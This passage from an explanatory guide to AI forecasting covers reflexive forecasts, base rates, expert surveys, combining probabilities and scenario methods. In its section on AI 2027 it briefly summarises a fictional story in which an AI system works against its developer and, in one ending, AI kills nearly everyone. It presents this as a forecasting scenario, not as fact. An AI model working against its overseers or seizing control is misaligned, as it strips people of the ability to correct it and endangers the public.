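If the forecaster publishes 16%, the ministry spends a lot and the result is 13%. If the forecaster expects this and publishes 13%, the ministry spends less and the result is 14.5%. Among forecasts above 10%, only 14% comes true, because the spending it causes lowers the result to 14%. The forecaster can find this figure by writing the result as a function of the forecast, setting the two equal and solving.

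In practice, nobody knows a ministry's reaction so precisely. Some situations also have more than one forecast that would come true if people believed it. For example, if a teaching platform is useful only when many schools share lessons on it, most schools will join if they believe a forecast that most will, and hardly any will join if they believe a forecast that hardly any will. An honest forecaster would publish both possibilities and explain that the result depends on what schools expect of one another.

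Claims that a technology is inevitable can have a similar effect. People who believe they can't influence AI may stop trying, which leaves the decisions to those who are building it. Dotson (2015) discusses the social processes that lead people to see a technology as unavoidable. Mechanize would benefit if more people thought full automation was certain, since it could then find staff and investors more easily. Its argument could still be right, but this interest is a good reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

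Most forecasts have too few readers to change anything, so a forecaster should first ask who will read this one and what they could do about it. If a ministry with money to spend will read it, it helps to publish one forecast that assumes no response and another that includes the likely response. For the example above, these would be 16% and 14%.

This approach can also give forecasters an excuse, because one who predicted a disaster that never came can always say that the warning worked. To prevent this, the forecaster should write down in advance which responses would count and how much each would change the result. If the ministry spends nothing extra and only 12% of students need help, the forecast of 16% was too high, and reflexivity does not explain the error.

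## Putting probabilities on the outcomes

In the running example, the projected share of US firms using AI at the end of 2030 is 38%, 52% or 59%, depending on the ceiling, and a restrictive law would lower any of these by ten percentage points. To turn these projections into a forecast, the forecaster has to decide how likely each one is, and every source of probabilities can be wrong in its own way.

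### Where probabilities come from

Most forecasters start with a *base rate*, which is how often similar things have happened before. To estimate the chance of a restrictive law if no serious AI incident happens, a forecaster might count how often Congress passed such laws for earlier technologies. In an invented count, it did so for one of eight technologies within ten years of their becoming common. That is 12.5% in ten years, or about 5% in four if the risk is the same every year. If the forecaster counts only technologies that had already met local opposition, as data centres have in Texas, the count might be two in five over ten years, or about 18% in four. The running example's figure of 0.10 lies between the two four-year estimates. Both base rates are valid, and the data don't show which group AI belongs to.

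Base rates are least helpful for events without a precedent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), several economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever had. But unprecedented things do happen, so an event's probability isn't zero just because it has never occurred. Laplace's rule is a crude correction that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. An event that has never occurred in 20 comparable cases then gets a probability of 1 in 22, or about 5%.

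Expert panels can take account of facts that no historical count includes. But people who build AI may know little about how firms buy software, and some have a financial interest in AI's success. The experts who respond may also differ from those who don't. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) invited 4,866 experts to a survey that took eight hours on average, and 147 completed it. Respondents were paid $100 an hour, which presumably helped, but with a response rate of 3%, people who are especially enthusiastic or worried about AI could easily be overrepresented.

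*Superforecasters* are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most of those in the survey had finished in the top 2% in at least one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Superforecasters tend to be good at weighing base rates against news, and they have stayed accurate on geopolitical questions for several years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* acknowledges that it is not yet known whether people who are accurate over short periods are also accurate five to eight years ahead.

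Prediction platforms collect forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, and some let people bet money. Their forecasts can change within minutes of a new model's release. Distant questions are a problem for betting markets because a bet ties up money. Suppose a contract pays $1 in four years and a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere. Unless the platform pays interest, a trader who is 90% sure of winning should pay no more than about 77 cents, which looks like a probability of 77%. Platforms without betting avoid this problem, but their users have less reason to correct old forecasts or to avoid copying one another.

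AI systems can also forecast, and they can answer a thousand questions for less than one expert would charge for an afternoon. Testing them on past events is difficult because their training data may include the outcomes. As with simulated expert panels, repeated answers from one model aren't independent. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues for combining superforecasters with AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right.

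### Three levels of AI progress by 2030

The survey by Karger and colleagues is among the most detailed attempts to put probabilities on AI's economic effects. Researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities ran it from October 2025 to February 2026. Their final sample contained 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

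They described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and it can resolve most customer complaints. Robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than people do.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days, and a company could replace nearly all of its customer-service staff. Robotaxis can go wherever a human driver can, and robots do the dishes as fast as most people in any American home.
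- **Rapid.** No freelance programmer, call-centre worker, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform AI. Research that once took years takes days, weeks or months. AI writes prize-winning novels, and robots will fix the plumbing in any home in the world.

A capability counts only if AI can do the work for no more than a person's pay for the same time, and about as reliably as a professional. The scenarios don't cover adoption. Under the moderate one, AI could handle nearly all of the imaginary bank's calls, but the bank might still have thousands of people answering the phone.

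On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters averaged 45.0% for slow and 12.6% for rapid. Economists disagreed widely with one another. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario 60% or more, while another quarter gave it less than 17%.

Each respondent then made economic forecasts, both overall and assuming each scenario in turn came true. A forecast that depends on such an assumption is a *conditional forecast*. The table gives the economists' medians.

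| Economists' median forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation, start of 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Labour force participation, start of 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
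| Working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |

Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The overall growth forecast of 2.5% is close to recent growth, but higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, most of which were around 2%.

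The growth figures fit together well. Weighting the three conditional forecasts for 2025 to 2029 by the scenario probabilities gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5%. The same calculation for working hours gives 12.6%, well above the overall figure of 10.1%. This gap doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers, and medians don't have to add up as averages do.

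Economists forecast growth of only 3.3% even if machines could outperform nearly everyone. They mostly attributed this to slow and uneven diffusion, but also mentioned shortages of power and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. The dates matter too, because the scenarios describe capabilities at the end of 2030, while the growth forecast ends in 2029 and the participation forecast is for the beginning of 2030. The most capable systems in the rapid scenario might therefore arrive after the period these forecasts cover. The forecasts for 2050 don't have this problem, but the economists' median for growth is still only 3.5%, compared with 5.3% for the AI specialists.

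Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in labor force participation by 2050 under the rapid scenario to AI, equivalent to about 10 million jobs. They multiply the 4.2-point difference between the rapid forecast (55.0%) and the slow one (59.2%) by about 270 million adults, which gives 11 million, and round down. The result counts people who would neither have a job nor be looking for one, so it leaves out anyone who loses a job and keeps searching. They also point out that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from a slow one in ways unrelated to AI's capabilities. The difference between the two conditional forecasts is therefore only a rough estimate of AI's effect.

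Groups disagreed more about which jobs would be lost. Under rapid progress, economists expected white-collar work to make up about 20% of the labour force in 2050, while AI specialists expected 18% and superforecasters 16%.

### What the forecasters disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' forecasts by source. For GDP growth up to 2030, disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress accounted for 0.3% of the variation, while disagreement about what would happen at a given level of progress accounted for 16.1%. Nearly all the rest was uncertainty within each economist's own forecast.

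This suggests that a forecaster predicting growth should spend more time on adoption and its effects than on the next model's test scores. The evidence is less decisive than it looks, because each scenario combines software with robots. Two economists might imagine different machines when they read "rapid", and their disagreement about capability would count as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, since those who departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in office work and slower progress in robotics.

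The same analysis shows how uncertain the economists are about growth in the rapid scenario. Their median range for yearly growth in 2045–2049 is 1.0% to 7.0%, with a one-in-ten chance of growth below that range and the same chance of growth above it. Growth of 1.0% would be disappointing by present standards, while 7.0% would double the economy every ten years.

### The standing panel in 2026

A single survey soon goes out of date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a monthly survey about AI, usually known as LEAP, of experts, superforecasters and the public. In February 2026 it included a shorter version of Karger and colleagues' questions. The median economist in LEAP gave rapid progress a 20% probability, compared with 10% in the original survey. (The 14% above is a mean, which a few high answers pull up.) Superforecasters' median rose from 10% to 15%.

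Opinion may have shifted over the winter, when several much better models came out, or LEAP may have recruited different people. Economists' median forecast of growth up to 2030 was 2.5% in both surveys, even though the forecast probability of rapid progress doubled. This is what one would expect if each scenario has only a modest effect on growth before 2030.

LEAP can follow the same people over time, which gives better evidence of changing opinion. In its eighth wave, in April and May, 264 experts and superforecasters again answered a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact by 2040. The scale had ten levels, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

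In the same wave, the median expert gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 50% chance of existing by 2050, assuming it would exist before 2100. That assumption had a probability of 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The same calculation gives 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. The headline "experts expect AGI in 2050" would leave out the condition and make the experts sound more confident than they are.

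Near-term forecasts can become outdated quickly. The median expert predicted that the longest task an AI system could complete with 80% success at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours of human work. METR's best measurement was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and reached 3.1 hours before it closed, with more than seven months of 2026 left.

The tenth wave, from June and July, focused on benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress was rapid by 2030, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. Forecasters expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 after rapid progress and 1.65 million after slow progress. They expected life satisfaction to stay almost flat in either case. Many doubted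 that new treatments would reduce deaths soon, since poverty and weak health systems keep existing treatments from many patients. Their disease forecasts therefore depend partly on whether they expect AI to make poor countries richer.

### How the question changes the answer

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecast date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. This 69-year gap probably comes mostly from how the questions were worded. A job consists of tasks, so machines that were better at every task could presumably do every job, and the questionnaire asked respondents to ignore adoption in both cases. People evidently picture something different when they think about occupations instead of tasks.

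Such answers can also change a lot in a short time. Sarma and colleagues note that the forecast date for full automation was 48 years earlier than in the survey conducted a year before, and the date for outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier. They add that different ways of asking about the same definition can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. A forecaster should therefore not treat a five-year difference between two surveys as meaningful before comparing their questions word by word.

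In LEAP's first survey, forecasters estimated what *percentage of panelists* would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Karger and colleagues asked for the *probability* that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. Suppose a forecaster is certain that 30% of the panel will choose slow, 48% moderate and 22% rapid. For rapid, they would answer 22% to the LEAP question and zero to the other, even though their opinion about AI is the same. The Forecasting Research Institute at first described LEAP's percentages as probabilities, but later corrected the wording.

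Karger and colleagues also showed respondents some of those earlier LEAP results. Before estimating the probability of the moderate scenario, respondents could see that LEAP's experts had averaged 47.9%, and the economists then averaged 47.4%. The two groups might have agreed anyway, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would have been if the economists hadn't been shown the experts' average. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have kept the economic forecasts too close to the past.

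A single document can define the outcome being forecast in two different ways. The main text of the LEAP report on AGI sets the standard as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote describes it as *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. A system could meet the main text's lower standard years before it meets the one in the footnote.

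### Combining several forecasts

Averaging forecasts is a reasonable way to start, because the mistakes of different forecasters partly cancel out. The median is safer when a few answers are extreme, but when the probabilities have to add up to 100%, their medians may not. The medians for LEAP's superforecasters were 26% for slow progress, 54% for moderate and 15% for rapid, which add up to 95%. Dividing each by 0.95 brings the total to 100% and raises rapid progress to about 16%.

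Ranges are harder to combine. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance that between 35% and 45% of firms will use AI in 2030, and another gives the same chance to a range of 55% to 65%. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 45% to 55%, a range both forecasters consider unlikely. The alternative is to *pool* the forecasts, treating each forecaster as equally likely to be right. If both forecasts are bell-shaped, pooling gives an 80% range of about 37% to 63%.

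Karger and colleagues calculated both kinds of range for the same economists. For growth up to 2030 in the rapid scenario, taking the median of each end gives 1.2% to 5.5%, and pooling gives 1.2% to 6.4%. They prefer the medians for accuracy, citing evidence that pooled ranges tend to be too wide, but use pooling to study disagreement, which taking medians removes. Narrowing the range makes sense if forecasters differ because of random errors, but pooling better reflects their disagreement if they hold two incompatible theories of how firms adopt AI.

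How much the forecasters know in common also matters. Two people might both start at 50%, until one learns a fact about banks that raises her estimate to 70% and the other an unrelated fact about hospitals that raises his to 70% too. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew both facts should be more confident than either. Multiplying the odds gives (7 ÷ 3) × (7 ÷ 3) = 49 ÷ 9, a probability of 84%. If the same article had raised both estimates, 70% would be correct. In AI forecasting, most people read the same few charts and often one another's forecasts, so agreement among sources should usually add less confidence than it would if they were independent.

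A sensible procedure is to write down a base rate before looking at any survey, adjust it for specific evidence, and only then compare the result with outside forecasts. If the two differ widely, the forecaster should check whether they are forecasts of the same thing before averaging them. The average should give more weight to people with relevant skill, who might be economists for questions about employment and AI researchers for questions about what the systems can do.

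### The combined forecast for 2030

No survey asked about the running example's ceilings, so their weights have to come from judgment. Suppose the forecaster gives the 40% ceiling a probability of 0.3, the 70% ceiling 0.5 and the 95% ceiling 0.2. These weights are invented for illustration. The restrictive law keeps its probability of 0.22 and its assumed effect of ten points. If the law is independent of the ceiling, the probability of each pairing is the product of the two:

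| Ceiling | Restrictive law | Probability | Share of firms at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | No | 0.3 × 0.78 = 0.234 | 38% |
| 40% | Yes | 0.3 × 0.22 = 0.066 | 28% |
| 70% | No | 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.390 | 52% |
| 70% | Yes | 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.110 | 42% |
| 95% | No | 0.2 × 0.78 = 0.156 | 59% |
| 95% | Yes | 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.044 | 49% |

Grouping the rows gives a 0.41 chance that the share will be below 45%, a 0.43 chance that it will be from 45% to 55%, and a 0.16 chance that it will be above 55%. The most likely result and the median are both 52%. The mean is lower, at about 47%, because the results below 52% are on average further from 52% than the one result above it.

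Assuming that the law and the ceiling are independent is convenient but may be wrong. Congress might be more willing to restrict AI if nearly every firm could use it. Suppose the law's probability is 0.12 with the lowest ceiling, 0.22 with the middle one and 0.37 with the highest, which still gives 0.22 overall. The mean stays at 47%, because the law subtracts ten points whatever the ceiling. But the chance of a share above 55% falls from 0.16 to 0.13, because the law is now more likely when adoption would otherwise be highest.

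The table also treats each of the six results as exact, though a one-point change in the July 2026 reading alone would move the middle projection by about six points. If each result had a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of five points, the chances for the three ranges would be about 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24, and the middle range would no longer be the most likely. The running example keeps the simpler figures of 0.41, 0.43 and 0.16 because readers can check them by hand, but the difference between 0.41 and 0.43 is too small to rely on.

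### Why a detailed story is less likely

The most likely row, with a 70% ceiling and no law, has a probability of only 0.39. A forecaster might add that most of the new adopters are firms with fewer than 20 employees. If that detail has a probability of 0.6 given the rest of the scenario, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.39 × 0.6 = 0.23. This is the *conjunction rule*: the probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. Each further detail lowers the probability again unless it is certain to follow from the others.

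People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a simpler one that includes it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though relations break off in every future where both events happen. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could have misread the shorter one as meaning "without an invasion".

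The invasion supplies a reason for the break, which makes the break easier to imagine. Details in an AI scenario have the same effect. A page about falling prices, a popular accounting package and a nervous shop owner who finally adopts AI sounds more certain than the bare claim "Half of US firms use AI in 2030". The forecaster can guard against this by estimating the short claim first and never giving the longer story a higher probability.

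### Borrowing a probability

A survey's probability applies only to the scenario the survey described, not to others that resemble it. For example, the economists' 14% for rapid progress can't be used for the Anthropic Institute's extreme case, even though both describe very powerful AI. The survey's scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030, including household robots, while the Institute's case specifies how much firms use AI at the start of that year and leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Economists who assumed the survey's rapid scenario expected growth of about 3%, far below the Institute's 15%.

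The survey can still help if the forecaster estimates how the two are linked. Suppose the extreme case has a 0.20 chance of happening if progress is rapid and a 0.01 chance if it isn't, both invented. Its overall probability is then:

0.14 × 0.20 + 0.86 × 0.01 = 0.037

That is less than 4%, about a quarter of the borrowed figure. The 0.20 is a guess, but stating it lets other people dispute it. Copying the 14% directly would mean assuming, without saying so, that the two scenarios are equally likely.

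## Choosing and writing the scenarios

The most likely outcome in the running example, with a probability of 0.39, is that 52% of US firms use AI at the end of 2030 and no restrictive law has passed. Someone planning for that year will also want to know how this outcome came about and what could have gone differently. The forecast has six outcomes, and few readers would finish a full account of each, so the forecaster has to choose what to write. They can either write a single likely history, asking at each date what would most probably happen next, or write a set of scenarios that covers very different futures.

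### One history, a year at a time

In June 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo advertised a two-day event for people who wanted to write future histories of AI. Under the plan described in *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021), participants would read one another's histories, criticize the implausible parts, revise their own and repeat. For example, a critic might ask whether the US government would have stepped in by that point.

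Participants understood the task differently. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that some wrote timelines with dated events, as he did, while others wrote something closer to fiction, such as a story about a woman talking to her AI husband one day in 2035. Such a story may be more fun to read, but it leaves out the years leading up to that day, so nobody can check in 2028 whether the world is heading towards it.

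Kokotajlo's own history, *What 2026 looks like*, appeared that August. He wrote an account of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. He wanted a history that was not clearly less plausible than any other he knew of in similar detail, which is nearly the definition of a central scenario. He had earlier titled it his "median future", although medians apply to quantities and dates rather than whole histories. He admitted that he had to make a lot up to get the detail he wanted.

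Each year in such a history is a conditional forecast. Suppose each year's account has a 0.6 chance of being broadly right if all the earlier ones were. By the conjunction rule, the chance that all five years of a five-year history are broadly right is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The history could still be the best available, because a rival of similar detail might have only a 2% chance. A writer who works in order also has to explain how each year leads to the next. In the running example, the writer would have to explain the rise from 22% to 52% through the 32%, 39% and 46% that the curve with the 70% ceiling gives for the ends of 2027, 2028 and 2029.

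### How the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*

The best-known history of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI in the meantime, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until it reached an ending. It then scrapped the draft and started again. It also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how a situation might develop, and got feedback from more than 100 people.

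In the story, the AI agents of 2025 are impressive but unreliable. In 2026 a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to make its research on algorithms 50% faster, and AI starts to take some jobs. During 2027 the systems automate coding, then research, and then surpass people at all cognitive tasks. When researchers find signs that the latest system is working against the company, a committee must decide whether to slow down. In one ending the company keeps racing against China, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other the company slows down for a few months, and people stay in control.

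Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the team did much of its forecasting of computing power early and used the results in the story. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came later and mainly explained dates already in the story. Moving the main events to 2028 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes.

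Long narratives can fall out of step with the forecasts they are based on. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI slipped from 2027 to 2028 before AI 2027 was published, but the story kept its original timeline. A forecaster can avoid this by settling the numbers before writing the narrative.

The team considered its account up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because until then it could mostly extend trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, it expected AI to speed up AI research, an effect on which there was little past data. It thought the progress it described for 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the team estimated that events had so far moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

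### Was it the most likely case?

*AI 2027* was, by its authors' account, a forecast in outline but not in detail. They regarded 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians at publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. The most likely year falls before the median when a forecaster thinks an event may well come soon but could also take decades.

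By January 2026 the two medians had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035. Some newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode, 2027, with the newer medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, but counting from 2027 would add a year.

Lifland told Filan that on the most important points, such as government involvement and whether AI systems would develop goals of their own, the team tried to write what it thought most likely. But the team also had to give the AI systems in the story particular goals, and he recalled that it put the probability of the ones it chose at perhaps 10% or 20%. Any other specific choice would also have been unlikely, but a reader could easily take the detail for a confident prediction.

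He also pointed out a flaw in choosing the most likely event at every date. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. Any given month will most likely pass without such an event, so a scenario written this way never includes one. Yet the chance of getting through two years without one is 0.97²⁴, or 48%, and for five years it is only 16%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few surprises. However, any particular surprise would probably be wrong, and critics could easily attack it.

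Kahn and Wiener had the same difficulty with their surprise-free projection. One solution is to draw events at random according to their probabilities, as Gordon's cross-impact program does, and write up one of the resulting histories. That history would have a realistic number of surprises, though nearly all of them would differ from the ones that actually happen. For a short scenario, it's simpler to leave the surprises out of the story and widen the range around it.

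The team wrote the racing ending first, because it seemed the most plausible continuation. It then returned to the point of the committee's decision and wrote a second ending, in which people stay in control. Lifland told Filan that the team included both mainly because it wanted to show what success would involve and worried that a single ending would make it look more confident than it was. The team also tried to write an ending in which success didn't depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic. This may reflect how hard the problem is, or only the writers' assumptions about governments.

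*Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about AI, argues that the racing ending is the only realistic one and that the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". The AI 2027 team also thought the racing ending more likely, but two endings printed side by side look equally likely unless the writer gives a probability for each.

Writing out the steps can also reveal a gap in a plan. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives the example of a proposal to retrain displaced workers because retraining helped during earlier waves of automation. Anyone who tries to write a scenario where this happens in a world where AI can do all office work has to name the jobs those workers would train for. The imaginary bank could apply the same test to a plan to "redeploy" its call-centre staff without giving details.

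### Nearcasting

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed *nearcasting* as a way to reduce how much a writer has to invent. The writer assumes that a major development in AI happens in a world otherwise much like today's, and works out what people should or would do about it.

For the bank, the writer might assume that a system able to resolve every customer call goes on sale next month. The writer can then look up the bank's software contracts, its staff numbers and the regulator's current rules, which someone describing 2035 would have to guess. This nearcast is a conditional forecast, and it becomes less reliable the longer the system takes to arrive, since the bank may replace its software or a new law may change what the bank can do. It is still a good first draft, which the writer can adjust for whatever is likely to have changed by 2030.

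### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) built a contrasting set instead. It developed *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) quickly, for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. GO-Science began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: what AI can do, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes. Taking one outcome from each gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

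GO-Science narrowed the 32 possible futures with *morphological analysis*, which tests outcomes against each other in pairs instead of judging every complete future. Five uncertainties make ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, so there are 40 combinations to judge. If experts decided that unsafe AI and very wide use can't occur together, that would remove eight futures, because the other three uncertainties each have two possible outcomes. The actual tests left 13 futures, and experts' votes helped choose five that were sufficiently "diverse and interesting".

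A vote for diverse and interesting futures is a poor way to identify probable ones. GO-Science also deliberately left out futures that were mostly favourable, because it wanted to give policymakers problems to work on. The scenarios include no new UK policies, although GO-Science calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Anyone who read the scenarios as a forecast would therefore be too pessimistic.

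In its June 2026 update, the Government Office for Science separated the effect on jobs from adoption, since many firms could use AI without replacing many workers. This made six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. Their extremes alone would give 64 combinations, but the office again ended with five scenarios and gave no likelihoods. It added one of them, "Augmented Growth", to balance risks with opportunities. This scenario is an economic boom in which people stay involved in most tasks. In the most cautious scenario, "Slow Burn", adoption is concentrated in well-resourced firms that already work digitally, so it is the closest to the running example's 40% ceiling.

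The office acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI leads to more adoption. But very capable systems could also meet lasting legal, cultural and organisational barriers, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A set of contrasting scenarios can therefore leave out a future that well-informed people consider likely.

In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published four scenarios to 2030 in which progress in AI capability stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. A set like this is easy to compare with measured trends. But adoption could be high or low in any of the four, so the running example would need at least eight scenarios to cover every combination.

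### A larger set, with a different purpose

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, used the same kind of analysis between August 2024 and April 2025. CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer, which gives 512 combinations. It then looked for pairs and triplets of answers that made no sense or didn't matter to policymakers. For example, it ruled out futures in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others, the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, and countries have no agreement on AI safety. A Chinese developer with a lead of at least a year would meet the first two conditions, so even this exclusion depends on how the factors are worded.

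CFG also left out futures in which powerful models are free to download but nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy. Counting the scenarios in such a set therefore can't give a probability. If seven out of ten end badly, that may only reflect what the writers thought worth discussing.

CFG considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it. However, one takeaway in its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* is that futures without major disruption are unlikely. That may well be true, since existing AI systems alone could change a lot of work, but the scenarios aren't evidence for it because CFG didn't select them by likelihood.

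CFG had earlier cut rapid uptake and job losses from its list of core factors, which would cause more trouble for someone forecasting deployment. It cut them because both depend heavily on other factors, such as how capable the systems are and how fiercely developers compete. This helps to avoid counting one cause twice, but a forecaster who needs to know how many firms will use AI has to put uptake back.

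CFG then drafted each of its scenarios year by year, and 20 outside experts commented on the drafts. Forecasters can therefore combine the two procedures, using morphological analysis to help choose the end points and step-by-step writing to test whether a believable path leads to each one.

### Equations without data

Costa and Aparicio (2025), in *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to derive scenarios from published research. They searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, for work on AI that mentioned both a subject such as policy or the economy and a word such as "trends" or "forecasts". A program then grouped words that tend to appear together into six topics. One topic includes the words "gene", "protein", "cancer" and "breast", and another is about solar, wind and carbon. The topics reflect what researchers write about, which may differ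 from where AI will change society most. Retail and law, for instance, appear in none of the six topics.

Costa and Aparicio rated every topic "high" for impact, so the topics differed only in their ratings for uncertainty. Education, renewable energy and financial markets were rated "high", and the rest "medium". Costa and Aparicio don't describe how they chose these ratings, so nobody can repeat the exercise or find out why they considered medicine more predictable than education. They wrote four scenarios based on the three high-uncertainty topics, ranging from an optimistic future to an economic downturn.

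They then turned the scenarios into curves. The one for economic growth is:

E(t) = (E₀ + αA + βR) ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) + noise

Here A is the level of AI and digital education and R is the level of renewable energy, both from 0 to 1. The weights α and β set how much each contributes, k is the speed, and t₀ is the midpoint. Costa and Aparicio call E₀ the initial value. They had just chosen financial markets as one of three critical topics, but none of their equations include them. They report no values for the weights and don't fit the curves to any data.

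Such an equation can add very little. Suppose, for example, that E₀ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.3. A world with A and R both at 1 then levels off at 1.8, while a world with both at 0.2 levels off at 1.16. The optimistic world does better because somebody chose positive weights, and larger weights would make it do better still. The equation also gets the starting point wrong. With a speed of 1 and a midpoint in year five, the first world begins at 1.8 ÷ (1 + e⁵), or about 0.012, instead of at 1, the supposed initial value. The random noise makes the curves look more like real data, but its size is another assumption.

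The adoption curves in the running example also rest on invented ceilings, but they have to pass through two Census readings, and later readings can show them to be wrong. Readers of a scenario report should ask where an equation's parameters came from and what observation would contradict it. If these questions have no answer, the equation adds no information to the story.

### Points that rivals accept

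When two groups disagree about nearly everything, a forecaster can use a claim they both accept without first deciding which group is right. The AI Futures Project disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" about as much as well-informed people can disagree. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* traces the disagreement mainly to one event, AI entering a loop of improving itself. The project expects this within two to ten years, after which arguments about what AI can't do would no longer apply, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change.

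Five people from the two groups then looked for points of agreement and published them in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). According to an AI-generated abstract of the essay, both groups expect AI to have an economic impact comparable to that of the internet. They also expect that, through at least 2029, systems will still fail at routine tasks and be unsuitable where failure is unacceptable. They agree that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably pursue its developers' goals, so AI shouldn't control critical systems on its own. Both groups want independent audits and more openness from developers, and they support spreading AI's benefits through the economy.

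The paper's abstract probably makes the point about 2029 sound firmer than its five authors intended. Kokotajlo was one of them, and his median date for AGI at the time was around 2030. He must have thought there was a substantial chance of AGI before the end of 2029, so he could hardly have been certain that AI would still be failing at routine tasks then. The point makes more sense as something both sides think could easily happen.

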